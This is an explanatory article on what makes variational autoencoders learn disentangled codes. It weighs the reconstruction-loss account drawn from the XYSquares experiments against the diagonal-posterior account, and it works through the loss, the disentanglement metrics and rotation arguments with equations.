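# Do variational autoencoders disentangle mainly through their reconstruction loss?

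## What a VAE optimises and what counts as disentangled

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learns to compress data, most often images, into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the data from that list. Kingma and Welling introduced it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) as an efficient way to fit probabilistic models with hidden variables. When a VAE is trained on simple unlabelled pictures, one number in the list sometimes follows the object's horizontal position, another its size and another its colour, although nobody deliberately designed VAEs to do this. Researchers call this kind of code disentangled, and they disagree about why it arises.

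### The two networks and the code between them

The encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability distribution over codes, written $q(z|x)$. A code $z$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called latent coordinates, and ten is a common choice for $d$ on the standard benchmarks. For each coordinate $j$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$. These define a Gaussian whose noise is independent across coordinates, called the diagonal posterior. It is a posterior because it describes the plausible codes given the image, and it is diagonal because its covariance matrix is zero off the diagonal. The general method does not require this shape, which Kingma and Welling described in a footnote as a simplifying choice.

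Training needs an actual code, so the program samples one:

$$z = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\odot\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Writing the sample this way keeps all the randomness in $\varepsilon$, outside the network, so gradients can pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ back into the encoder. During training, the decoder maps the noisy code $z$ to a reconstructed image $\hat{x}$. If the noisy codes of two images overlap, the decoder will sometimes receive a $z$ that could have come from either image, and its output has to be a compromise between them. After training, most researchers drop the noise and use the mean $\mu(x)$ as the image's representation.

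The remaining component is the prior $p(z)$, a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on any image. It is usually the standard Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, whose coordinates are uncorrelated and each have mean zero and variance one. Its density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the prior is the same in every direction.

### The objective, term by term

For a single image, the loss of a β-VAE is

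$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[-\log p(x|z)\big]}_{\text{reconstruction loss}} + \beta\,\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)}_{\text{regulariser}}$$

The reconstruction loss is large when the decoder gives low probability to the image the code came from. The regulariser, or KL term, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior and is zero only when the two are the same. With $\beta = 1$, the full loss is the original VAE objective, and its negative is a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to the image. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) added the weight $\beta$ and set it above 1 to get disentangled codes.

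Both distributions in the KL term are Gaussian, so it has a closed form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

A coordinate with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ for every image adds nothing to the KL term and carries no information about the image. A coordinate with $\mu_j = 1$ and $\sigma_j = 0.1$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 - 1) \approx 2.3$ nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), mostly from the term $-\log\sigma_j^2$, which grows as $\sigma_j$ shrinks. Training therefore favours a small $\sigma_j$ only where it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises $\beta$ times the KL term.

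What the reconstruction loss looks like in practice depends on how one models a pixel. Suppose that each of the $N$ pixel values equals the decoder's output plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance $s^2$. Then

$$-\log p(x|z) = \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \frac{N}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)$$

The last term is a constant, which leaves the squared error: up to scale, this is the mean squared error (MSE). Suppose instead that each pixel is a coin flip (a Bernoulli variable) that comes up white with probability $\hat{x}_i$. Then

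$$-\log p(x|z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[x_i\log\hat{x}_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-\hat{x}_i)\big]$$

which is the binary cross-entropy (BCE). Kingma and Welling proposed the Bernoulli decoder for binary data and the Gaussian one for real-valued data, though their Gaussian decoder also predicted the variance. Later practice is looser. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and used a Bernoulli decoder for all of them, colour images included. MSE and BCE are both pixel-wise losses. Each is a sum of separate comparisons, one per pixel, with no term for where a pixel lies or what its neighbours show.

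In the Gaussian version, the effect of $\beta$ depends on the assumed pixel variance $s^2$. Multiplying the whole loss by $2s^2$ gives, apart from a constant, the summed squared error plus $2s^2\beta$ times the KL term, so doubling the variance has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Averaging the squared error over pixels instead of summing it makes a much bigger difference. For a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, $\beta = 1$ with an average is equivalent to $\beta = 4096$ with a sum. One therefore cannot directly compare values of $\beta$ from different papers. When Higgins and colleagues compared models of different sizes, they multiplied $\beta$ by the number of latent coordinates and divided it by the number of input values.

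### Factors, and the images that supply them

A ground-truth factor is a quantity, such as x position or hue, that a dataset's creators varied to generate its images. In a disentangled representation, each ground-truth factor has its own latent coordinate. For Higgins and colleagues, this means that a single coordinate responds to a single factor and changes relatively little when the others vary. Locatello and colleagues point out that the field has no universally accepted formal definition of disentanglement. The strict requirement of one coordinate per factor often fits only toy datasets with predefined factors, according to *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025).

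Statistical independence between coordinates is not enough for disentanglement. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, produces uncorrelated coordinates from any dataset, but Higgins and colleagues observe that these do not in general line up with the factors.

Because the definition refers to known factors, most of the evidence comes from images rendered or photographed for a grid of factor values. Four datasets recur in the debate.

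| Dataset | What an image shows | Factors (number of values, for the first two) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | One white shape on black, 64 by 64 pixels | Shape (3: square, ellipse, heart), scale (6), rotation (40), x position (32), y position (32) |
| 3D Shapes | One coloured solid in the middle of a room | Floor hue (10), wall hue (10), object hue (10), scale (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
| Cars3D | A computer-rendered car | Car model, azimuth (the viewing direction around the car), elevation |
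| Small NORB | A greyscale photograph of a toy animal, person, aeroplane, truck or car | Toy category, azimuth, elevation, lighting |

*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains every combination of factor values exactly once, in 737,280 images. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) also contains every combination exactly once, in 480,000 images, and the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists all its values. The factors in both datasets are therefore independent by construction.

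Matthey and colleagues also chose the spacing of the values. They used the smallest steps that still made every image different, so two neighbouring images along a factor differ in as few pixels as the resolution allows. Small NORB seemed the hardest of the eight datasets in Locatello and colleagues' study for their models to reconstruct.

### Two scores: MIG and DCI

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap, or MIG. The mutual information between a latent coordinate $z_j$ and a factor $v_k$ is how much knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about the factor, $I(z_j; v_k) = H(v_k) - H(v_k|z_j)$, where $H$ is entropy. It is zero when the two are independent and reaches $H(v_k)$ when the coordinate fully determines the factor. The gap for each factor is the difference between the highest and second-highest mutual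 information across coordinates, divided by the factor's entropy. MIG is the average of these gaps over all factors and lies between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a dataset has 16 equally common x positions (an entropy of 4 bits) and 8 equally common hues (3 bits), and two codes, A and B, have three coordinates each. The three middle columns show mutual information in bits.

| Code and factor | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ | Gap ÷ entropy |
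|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, x position | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.8 / 4 = 0.70 |
| A, hue | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.8 / 3 = 0.60 |
| B, x position | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 / 4 = 0.05 |
| B, hue | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 / 3 = 0.10 |

Code A has a MIG of 0.65 and code B a MIG of 0.075. Code B scores lower because it spreads each factor over two coordinates. It need not contain less information overall, since both factors may still be recoverable from $z_1$ and $z_2$ together.

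MIG can give a perfect score to a code that mixes two factors in a single latent. Suppose that $z_1$ carried all 4 bits about position and all 3 bits about hue, and the other latents carried none. Both ratios would equal 1, and so would the MIG. *FAVAE* (2019) encountered this problem on simple data when $\beta$ was large, and excluded such cases.

Studies also differ in what they feed into the metric. Chen and colleagues used sampled codes, whereas Locatello and colleagues used the means, sorted into 20 bins. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) compared the two versions and found lower scores for the sampled codes, as one would expect from the noise that sampling adds.

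Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, propose three criteria, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, together known as DCI. They train a predictor, or probe, to recover each factor from the code and measure how much each coordinate contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement is high when each coordinate matters for only one factor, while completeness is high when each factor needs only one coordinate. Informativeness is how accurately the probe recovers the factors. The overloaded coordinate that gets a perfect MIG would score 1 for completeness but 0 for disentanglement if it mattered equally for both factors. A single DCI score reported in a paper is usually the disentanglement score.

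The choice of probe changes the DCI score even when the codes are the same, so a score means little unless the probe is named. On rendered images of a teapot with varying pose and colour, Eastwood and Williams measured a plain VAE's disentanglement as 0.67 with a linear probe and 0.86 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. For PCA, the scores were 0.29 and 0.50.

Some factors cannot get a perfect completeness score. Rotation, for example, is circular, and a circle cannot be mapped onto one coordinate with a Gaussian prior without a break somewhere. Higgins and colleagues found that their β-VAE encoded rotation on dSprites in two coordinates that behaved roughly like a sine and a cosine.

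### Why the choice of axes is a puzzle

Take two independent factors, $a$ and $b$, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and a perfectly disentangled code $z = (a, b)$. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees and, for convenience, flip the sign of one axis:

$$z_1' = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

No information has gone missing, because $a = (z_1' + z_2')/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (z_1' - z_2')/\sqrt{2}$. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images as before. Distances survive as well: two images whose factors differ by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ had codes at a squared distance of $\Delta a^2 + \Delta b^2$, and

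$$\frac{(\Delta a + \Delta b)^2}{2} + \frac{(\Delta a - \Delta b)^2}{2} = \Delta a^2 + \Delta b^2$$

The new codes also match the prior, as the old ones did. Each new coordinate has variance $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$. Since the coordinates are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, they are independent, so the new codes follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$.

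But the code is no longer disentangled, because raising $a$ by 1 moves both coordinates by about 0.71. Each coordinate now has half a bit of mutual information with each factor, so every gap is zero and the MIG is 0. The DCI disentanglement is 0 for the same reason. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses an evenly mixed code like this one to show that a linear probe can recover every factor perfectly even when the code gets the worst possible disentanglement score.

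Eastwood and Williams trace the problem to linear factor analysis, which is older than VAEs. Statisticians have long known that if the factors' distribution is rotationally symmetric, the factors can be identified only up to a rotation. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) proved a similar result for VAEs in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. With a rotationally symmetric prior, the idealised objective takes the same value under every rotation of the code, as long as the encoder's noise can rotate with it. Locatello and colleagues proved a more general impossibility theorem for learning without labels, which extends beyond Gaussian factors and rotations.

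Yet trained models do align with the axes, at least sometimes. Higgins and colleagues reported that the position coordinates of their β-VAE on dSprites lined up with horizontal and vertical. They found such alignment very common in practice, though they noted that nothing guarantees it. Pairs of diagonal directions would have described the same positions equally well, so something in the model, the loss or the data must cause the alignment.

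Researchers disagree about what makes VAEs disentangle. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, attribute disentanglement mainly to the reconstruction loss and its interaction with the data. They argue that pixel-wise distances between benchmark images happen to correspond to distances between the images' factors, and that VAEs arrange their codes according to those pixel-wise distances. Rolínek and colleagues attribute disentanglement to the diagonal posterior, because noise that is independent in each coordinate favours decoders in which different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions of pixel space. Chen and colleagues credit the regulariser, whose KL term contains a penalty on total correlation, a measure of how far the latent coordinates are from being statistically independent. These explanations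 share some components. Rolínek and colleagues' mechanism works through the squared reconstruction error, and Michlo and colleagues accept that the regulariser has to make the codes of different images overlap before the reconstruction loss can rearrange them.

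## The case for the reconstruction loss

Michlo and colleagues begin with the mistakes that the decoder makes when the noisy codes of different images overlap. Training can reduce the loss from these mistakes by giving neighbouring codes to images with a low reconstruction loss between them. If those images also have similar factor values, the code becomes organised by the factors.

### How noise brings similar images together

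Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, had already worked out much of this mechanism, starting from the KL term. A VAE can lower that term by moving the means of different images closer together or by widening the noise around each mean, both of which make the posteriors overlap more. When two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have overlapping posteriors, a code sampled for $x_2$ will sometimes fall where the posterior of $x_1$ is denser, and the best possible decoder then gives a higher probability to $x_1$. This error adds little to the reconstruction loss if the two images are nearly the same and a lot if they are very different. For a given amount of overlap, the loss is therefore lowest when images that are close in data space also have codes that are close in latent space. Burgess and colleagues call this property locality.

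With squared error, one can write down the cost of the mistakes exactly. Suppose that every image in the dataset is equally common and that the decoder is flexible enough to output any picture for any code. For a code $z$, let $r_a(z)$ be the probability that it came from image $x_a$. The output with the lowest expected error is the average of all the images, weighted by these probabilities, and the squared error that remains is

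$$\sum_{a<b} r_a(z)\,r_b(z)\,\|x_a - x_b\|^2$$

A pair of images adds to this sum only if $z$ could plausibly have come from either of them, and its contribution is proportional to the squared pixel distance between them. For an idealised VAE, the reconstruction loss therefore depends on the dataset only through the pairwise distances between images, while the KL term depends only on the codes.

A small example shows how this produces an order. A white square, 8 pixels wide and 8 high, appears at 0, 4 or 8 pixels from the left edge of a black image. If black is 0 and white is 1, the summed squared error between two images is 64 when the square shifts by 4 pixels and 128 when it shifts by 8. Suppose the codes for the three images lie on a line, where only neighbouring codes overlap and each pair overlaps by the same amount. In the order 0, 4, 8, both overlapping pairs have an error of 64.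 In the order 4, 0, 8, the errors are 64 and 128, so confusing neighbouring codes adds one and a half times as much to the loss. The spatial order therefore gives the lower loss, although nothing in the loss refers to position.

If the codes do not overlap at all, each $z$ could have come from only one image. Every product $r_a r_b$ is then close to zero, and all orders give about the same loss. Michlo and colleagues compare such a model to a lookup table. Burgess and colleagues showed an intermediate case with images of a soft round blob that varied only in x and y position. A standard VAE with $\beta = 1$ spread the blob's position over four latent coordinates. Small changes to the code usually moved the blob a little, but at certain boundaries the blob jumped, and reconstructions near those boundaries sometimes contained two blobs. With $\beta = 150$, the model used two coordinates, and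 small steps along either produced small changes in the image.

Michlo and colleagues claim that the regulariser controls how often the decoder makes mistakes, and that the reconstruction loss controls which mistakes are penalised least. $\beta$ can therefore have a large effect even if they are right.

### Perceived distance

To turn this into something measurable, Michlo and colleagues define the perceived distance between two images in a dataset. It is the reconstruction loss that results from treating one image as the decoder's output for the other:

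$$d_{\text{pcv}}(x^{(a)}, x^{(b)}) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}(x^{(a)}, x^{(b)})$$

The distance is "perceived" only metaphorically, since it depends only on the dataset and the loss and can be calculated before training any network. Michlo and colleagues derive it by assuming a decoder that reproduces the dataset perfectly, so that each mistake yields a clean copy of some other image. They acknowledge that regularised VAEs do not reach this point. The assumption matters little for squared error, because the decoder that outputs weighted averages gives the same pairwise distances without it. They use MSE unless they specify otherwise, and they expect similar results from other pixel-wise losses such as BCE.

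Michlo and colleagues compare this with a ground-truth distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two images' factor values. For example, images that differ by three steps of x position and one step of size have a distance of four. They chose this measure because it matches the datasets' structure as grids of factor values, but they concede that it may not be the best choice for every factor.

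"Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement" illustrates, with distance matrices for four datasets, that on the common benchmarks the perceived distance between two images, as measured by the reconstruction loss, often rises with the distance between their ground-truth factors. The paper argues that this correlation is unintended and arises because the benchmarks render objects in small steps, so neighbouring images share most of their pixels. A VAE that arranges its codes by perceived distance will then score well on disentanglement "by accident".

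If this is the cause, a VAE should fail on images whose factors are obvious to a person but whose perceived distances carry no information about those factors. Michlo and colleagues wanted distances that gave the model no order to find. They argue that distances that contradicted the factors would make a less demanding test, because the model could still find an order, though an incorrect one. They were inspired by a chess piece that always stands in the middle of a square. Comparing two pictures of the board pixel by pixel shows whether the piece has moved, but not how far.

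### The XYSquares experiment

The dataset they built on this idea, XYSquares, contains 64 by 64 pixel images of three squares on a black background. Each square is 8 by 8 pixels. One is pure red, one pure green and one pure blue, so each occupies its own colour channel and cannot hide another. The squares move on an 8 by 8 grid whose cells are as wide as a square. The six factors are the x and y positions of the three squares, and each factor takes eight values, which gives $8^6 = 262{,}144$ images.

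Each image consists of $64 \times 64 \times 3 = 12{,}288$ values. Moving one square to any other cell turns 64 of those values from 1 to 0 and another 64 from 0 to 1, which gives

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{128}{12{,}288} \approx 0.0104$$

The result is the same whether the square moves one cell or seven, and it also holds for a diagonal move, which changes two factors at once.

Two random images usually differ in the positions of all three squares. Each square has a 1 in 64 chance of being in the same cell in both images, so the expected MSE is $3 \times \tfrac{63}{64} \times 0.0104 \approx 0.0308$. Michlo, James and Klein (2022) measured the same average, 0.0308, between random images in *Data Overlap*, the extended version of the study. Along each of the six factors, they measured an average of 0.0104, with a standard deviation of zero. Before training, they rescaled the pixel values by the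 same amount in all three channels, so equal distances stayed equal.

They trained two kinds of model. One was an ordinary β-VAE. The other, the Ada-GVAE, gets extra help during training, and Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, designed it for images that come in pairs. The two images in a pair have the same values for some factors and different values for others, but the model gets no labels for which factors changed, or how many. For each latent coordinate $i$, the training program computes the KL divergence $\delta_i$ between the two images' posteriors. It then sets a threshold halfway between the extremes:

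$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\max_i \delta_i + \min_i \delta_i\big)$$

Coordinates with $\delta_i < \tau$ presumably carry the shared factors. For each of these coordinates, the program replaces the two images' posteriors with their average, then applies the β-VAE loss to both images. A shared coordinate can therefore hold only one value for the pair, which pushes the differences between the images into the remaining coordinates.

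Locatello and colleagues proved that pairs of this kind can identify the factors, up to reordering the coordinates and re-expressing each one separately. The theorem assumes unlimited data, continuous factors, a smooth and invertible process that turns factors into images, a known number of changed factors and enough variety in which factors a pair shares. It does not apply directly to XYSquares, where each factor has eight separate values. The pairs still carry information about rows and columns, so if an Ada-GVAE fails on XYSquares, it is not because the pairs lack relevant information. Michlo and colleagues drew the number of changed factors uniformly from one to six. If each changed factor is equally likely to take any of its seven other values, the red square is 3.5 times as likely to move to a given cell in its own row or column as to a given cell elsewhere.

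Michlo and colleagues report that both models had extremely poor MIG and DCI disentanglement scores on XYSquares, compared with dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and Small NORB. Both models also needed much smaller values of $\beta$ on XYSquares. Since a method with extra supervision did badly, the researchers consider it highly likely that other unsupervised methods would too.

The comparison rests on 160 training runs, one for each combination of two models, five datasets, eight values of $\beta$ and two latent sizes (9 and 25 coordinates). Michlo and colleagues compare the highest score among the 16 runs for each model and dataset. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can disentangle a dataset at all, but it gives little idea of how reliably the model does so, because the results of unsupervised VAEs vary a lot with the random seed. They acknowledge this limitation and attribute it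 to the computation required, about 640 hours for this sweep alone. Having only one seed per combination seems unlikely to explain a failure across all the settings. A bigger worry is that XYSquares differs from the other datasets in more than its distances. It has three objects instead of one, all its factors are positions, and only one value in 64 is lit in each channel.

### Moving the cells closer together

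A further experiment deals with most of that worry, because it changes the distances and leaves the rest of the dataset nearly alone. Michlo and colleagues kept the three squares, the six factors and the eight values per factor, but reduced the spacing between neighbouring positions from 8 pixels to 7, then 6, and so on down to 1. With a spacing of less than 8 pixels, a square overlaps with its own neighbouring positions. If it moves $k$ steps along one axis at a spacing of $s$ pixels, the perceived distance is

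$$\text{MSE} = \frac{16 \cdot \min(8,\, sk)}{12{,}288}$$

because each pixel of movement uncovers 8 pixels behind the square and covers 8 in front of it, until the old and new positions no longer overlap.

| Spacing | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 7 pixels | 0.0091 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 4 pixels | 0.0052 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
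| 2 pixels | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 |
| 1 pixel | 0.0013 | 0.0026 | 0.0052 | 0.0091 |

At a spacing of 1 pixel, every additional step increases the distance, but at 7 pixels immediate neighbours are only slightly closer than other pairs. Linking each position to its nearest neighbours would still recover the full order. Michlo and colleagues point out that random sampling seldom gives a VAE these informative pairs, so the dataset remains hard to learn.

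They trained both models at all eight spacings, with two values of $\beta$ and five runs per setting. MIG and DCI disentanglement improved as the spacing shrank. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a simple contrast between datasets would be, because the scores followed the distances across a graded series. Michlo, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Sequential Nature of States to Learn Features for Reinforcement Learning*, report the same pattern for MIG in a gridworld, a simple environment in which objects move from cell to cell.

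Moving the squares closer together also makes them differ in fewer pixels on average. The mean squared error between two random images works out to about 44 percent lower at a spacing of 1 pixel than at 8, which gives the regulariser more relative weight for a fixed $\beta$. This side effect probably does not explain the trend, because it is smaller than the roughly threefold difference between the two values of $\beta$ in the experiment, 0.001 and 0.00316. A full sweep of $\beta$ at each spacing would have been more convincing.

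### Repairing the loss with a blur

The spacing experiment changes the images. Michlo and colleagues also did the reverse, leaving the original XYSquares images as they were and changing the loss. They added a second MSE, computed on blurred copies of the image and its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}(x, \hat{x}) = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(\text{blur}(x),\, \text{blur}(\hat{x})\big), \qquad \alpha = 63^2 = 3{,}969$$

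The blur replaces each pixel with the average of the 63 by 63 pixels around it, separately for each colour. The loss still includes the ordinary MSE because the decoder has to produce sharp squares, and a blurred comparison alone might not have trained it to do so. The large weight compensates for the averaging, which shrinks the pixel values considerably.

Blurring restores an order because it spreads each small square into a faint patch about 70 pixels wide, so the patches overlap even if the squares are at opposite edges of the image. As the squares move apart, the patches overlap less, and the error between them grows. The table gives summed squared errors for a square that starts in the top left corner and moves right, with everything outside the image treated as black. The blurred term is already multiplied by $\alpha$.

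| Cells moved | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary term | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Blurred term | 190 | 472 | 754 | 1,072 | 1,354 | 1,636 | 1,918 |

The blurred term rises by a nearly constant amount with each cell, so the new perceived distance closely follows the ground-truth distance along an axis. With a narrower blur, it would have done so only for nearby cells.

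Michlo and colleagues compared the ordinary and blurred losses on both models, with two values of $\beta$, 25 latent coordinates and five runs per setting. The blurred loss significantly improved disentanglement. It also makes the reconstruction term larger, which weakens the regulariser by comparison, but this is unlikely to be the only reason for the improvement. In the earlier sweep, both models did badly on XYSquares under the ordinary loss at all eight values of $\beta$, from 0.000316 to 1.

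Of their experiments, this one bears most directly on the reconstruction loss. Changing the loss was enough to restore disentanglement, with the images, networks, prior and form of the noise unchanged. However, Michlo and colleagues chose a spatial blur because they already knew the factors were positions, and they warn that a loss suited to one factor may interfere with learning another. *Disentanglement using Vaes resembles distance learning and requires overlapping data* (2022), a master's dissertation on the same work, adds that one can learn such losses instead of designing them by hand.

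### Distances do not choose the axes

Perceived distances can explain why images with similar positions have similar codes, but they don't explain why x and y would lie along separate latent coordinates, which disentanglement also requires. Rotating all the codes together changes their coordinates but leaves the distances between them unchanged.

Michlo and colleagues recognise this and take it as a sign that VAEs disentangle by accident. But the distances alone cannot explain why VAEs disentangle, even by accident. Rolínek and colleagues show that rotating the whole code does not change the idealised loss, provided that the noise can rotate with it. A VAE with the usual prior can therefore favour some axes over others only if its noise cannot rotate with the code, as with a diagonal posterior.

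Burgess and colleagues also conceded that locality would not stop the axes from rotating relative to the factors. They proposed an additional pressure, which arises because some factors contribute more than others to the reconstruction, so the model gains by encoding them more precisely. Because the posterior is diagonal, the model can vary precision only between latent coordinates, which encourages each factor to line up with its own coordinate. In their account, this alignment comes from the reconstruction loss and the diagonal posterior together.

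In the gridworld study, the agent is an 8 by 8 pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time, so its positions in successive images do not overlap and a standard VAE learns poor features. Michlo and colleagues kept the pixel-wise loss and added a triplet loss, which compares the codes of three images: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ that should be close to the anchor, and a negative $n$ that should be further away.

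$$\ln\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(z^{(a)}, z^{(p)}) - d(z^{(a)}, z^{(n)})\big)\Big)$$

The triplet loss is small when the positive is much closer to the anchor than the negative is. The three images were chosen without labels from a record of the agent's random movements. The image closer in time to the anchor was used as the positive, on the assumption that it would usually also be closer in position.

Models with the triplet loss learned markedly better features. An agent using those features did better than one using the ordinary models' features at the simple task of travelling from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner. So a VAE can get useful latent distances from something other than its reconstruction loss, even where the pixel-wise distances are worthless. But Michlo and colleagues observed that the plain triplet loss could leave x and y at an arbitrary rotation, so they made an adaptive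 version that gives less weight to the coordinates in which the anchor and the negative differ least. This version produced the most useful features for the task.

### Why XYSquares cannot decide between the explanations

Michlo and colleagues varied the images, the loss, $\beta$ and the number of latent coordinates, but they gave every model the same form of noise, a diagonal posterior. Their experiments don't count against the diagonal-posterior view, because that view doesn't predict success on XYSquares.

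With the other two squares held still, the red square can occupy 64 cells, which gives 64 images. Every pair of these images is the same distance apart, so shuffling the cells in any way preserves all the pairwise distances. An idealised VAE's reconstruction loss depends on the images only through those distances, so giving each image the code of its shuffled counterpart leaves the loss unchanged. The average KL term does not change either, because the set of codes is the same. This holds with a diagonal posterior, any prior and any value of $\beta$.

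Suppose the codes for the red square form an 8 by 8 grid along two latent coordinates. There are $64!$ ways to assign the cells to the points of that grid, or roughly $10^{89}$, and all of them have the same loss. Only $2 \times (8!)^2$ of them, about 3 billion, keep the rows and columns of the image together so that each coordinate encodes one factor. The distances still separate the three squares, since moving two squares produces twice the distance of moving one, but they don't reflect the division of each square's position into x and y.

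Principal component analysis, which the diagonal-posterior explanation draws on, comes up equally empty. Treat the red channel of each of the 64 images as a vector. All the vectors have length 8, and they are mutually perpendicular because no two cells share a pixel. In coordinates with one axis per cell, their covariance matrix is

$$C = I - \tfrac{1}{64}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of 64 ones. This matrix has one eigenvalue of 0 and 63 eigenvalues of 1, which means that the images vary equally in 63 perpendicular directions. Since the squares move independently, the whole dataset has 189 such directions with equal variance. PCA has no reason to prefer any of them, or any rotation of them. Burgess and colleagues' additional pressure disappears as well, because all six factors have the same average distance of 0.0104 and none deserves more precision than the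 others.

Real networks are less flexible than the idealised ones in this argument. Convolutional layers, for example, treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. Michlo and colleagues noticed that a β-VAE with the ordinary loss placed a small subset of XYSquares images closer together than the distances could explain, although the model still did not score well. They suggested that biases in the networks might be responsible and left the question for future work.

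Moving the cells closer together and blurring the loss both restored disentanglement, but these results don't show which explanation is right either, because both manipulations also changed the geometry on which the diagonal-posterior view relies. That view requires different factors to change the image in perpendicular directions in pixel space. On the original XYSquares, the directions for moving a square one cell right and one cell down are 60 degrees apart, because the three images involved form an equilateral triangle. The angle is about 86 degrees at a spacing of 1 pixel. With the blurred term added to the loss, it is roughly 80 degrees for neighbouring cells, again treating everything outside the image as black. Each manipulation therefore gave the VAE both informative distances and nearly perpendicular factors.

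## The case for the diagonal posterior

Every VAE in the XYSquares experiments had a diagonal posterior. In complementary experiments, other researchers kept the images and the reconstruction loss the same but let the encoder's noise take any orientation, and most of the disentanglement disappeared. Rolínek and colleagues ran one of these experiments to test a theory of why the orientation of the noise matters.

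### Why the noise has to rotate with the code

Take a trained VAE and a rotation $U$, and build a second VAE whose encoder rotates every code by $U$ and whose decoder begins by undoing the rotation. With a standard Gaussian prior, both models give every image the same probability. Rolínek and colleagues' proof fits on one line:

$$p_U(x) = \int p(z)\,p(x|U^\top z)\,dz = \int p(Uz)\,p(x|z)\,dz = \int p(z)\,p(x|z)\,dz = p(x)$$

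The second step substitutes $Uz$ for $z$, which introduces no extra factor because rotations preserve volume. The third step holds because the prior is the same in every direction.

At $\beta = 1$, the negative of the VAE loss is known as the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and an equivalent way to write it is

$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \log p(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

where $p(z|x)$ is the true posterior, the exact distribution of codes that could have produced the image, given the decoder and the prior. The rotation turns $q(z|x)$ and $p(z|x)$ together, so the divergence between them stays the same, and so does the ELBO.

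The result for the ELBO holds only if the VAE can represent the rotated noise. Suppose that two coordinates have noise variances of 0.01 and 0.25. After a 45-degree rotation, the covariance matrix of the noise is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.13 & -0.12 \\ -0.12 & 0.13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of −0.12 mean that the errors in the two coordinates now tend to have opposite signs, which a diagonal posterior cannot express. A VAE with the rotated code therefore has to use noise of a different shape, and its loss changes. The loss stays the same only for rotations that just swap or flip axes, or that mix coordinates with equal noise. Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers adopted the diagonal posterior for computational convenience, which is why their title includes "by accident".

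### From diagonal noise to perpendicular columns

Early in training, Rolínek and colleagues' VAEs entered what they call a polarised regime, in which some latent coordinates switch off and the rest become precise. For a coordinate that has switched off, the encoder outputs a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every image, and the decoder ignores it. For an active coordinate, $\sigma_j^2$ is much smaller than 1. The KL term then reduces to a sum over the active coordinates:

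$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\ \text{active}}\big(\mu_j^2 - \log\sigma_j^2 - 1\big)$$

On five datasets, with two sizes of latent space each, this approximation stayed within 3 percent of the exact KL term for at least the last 90 percent of training.

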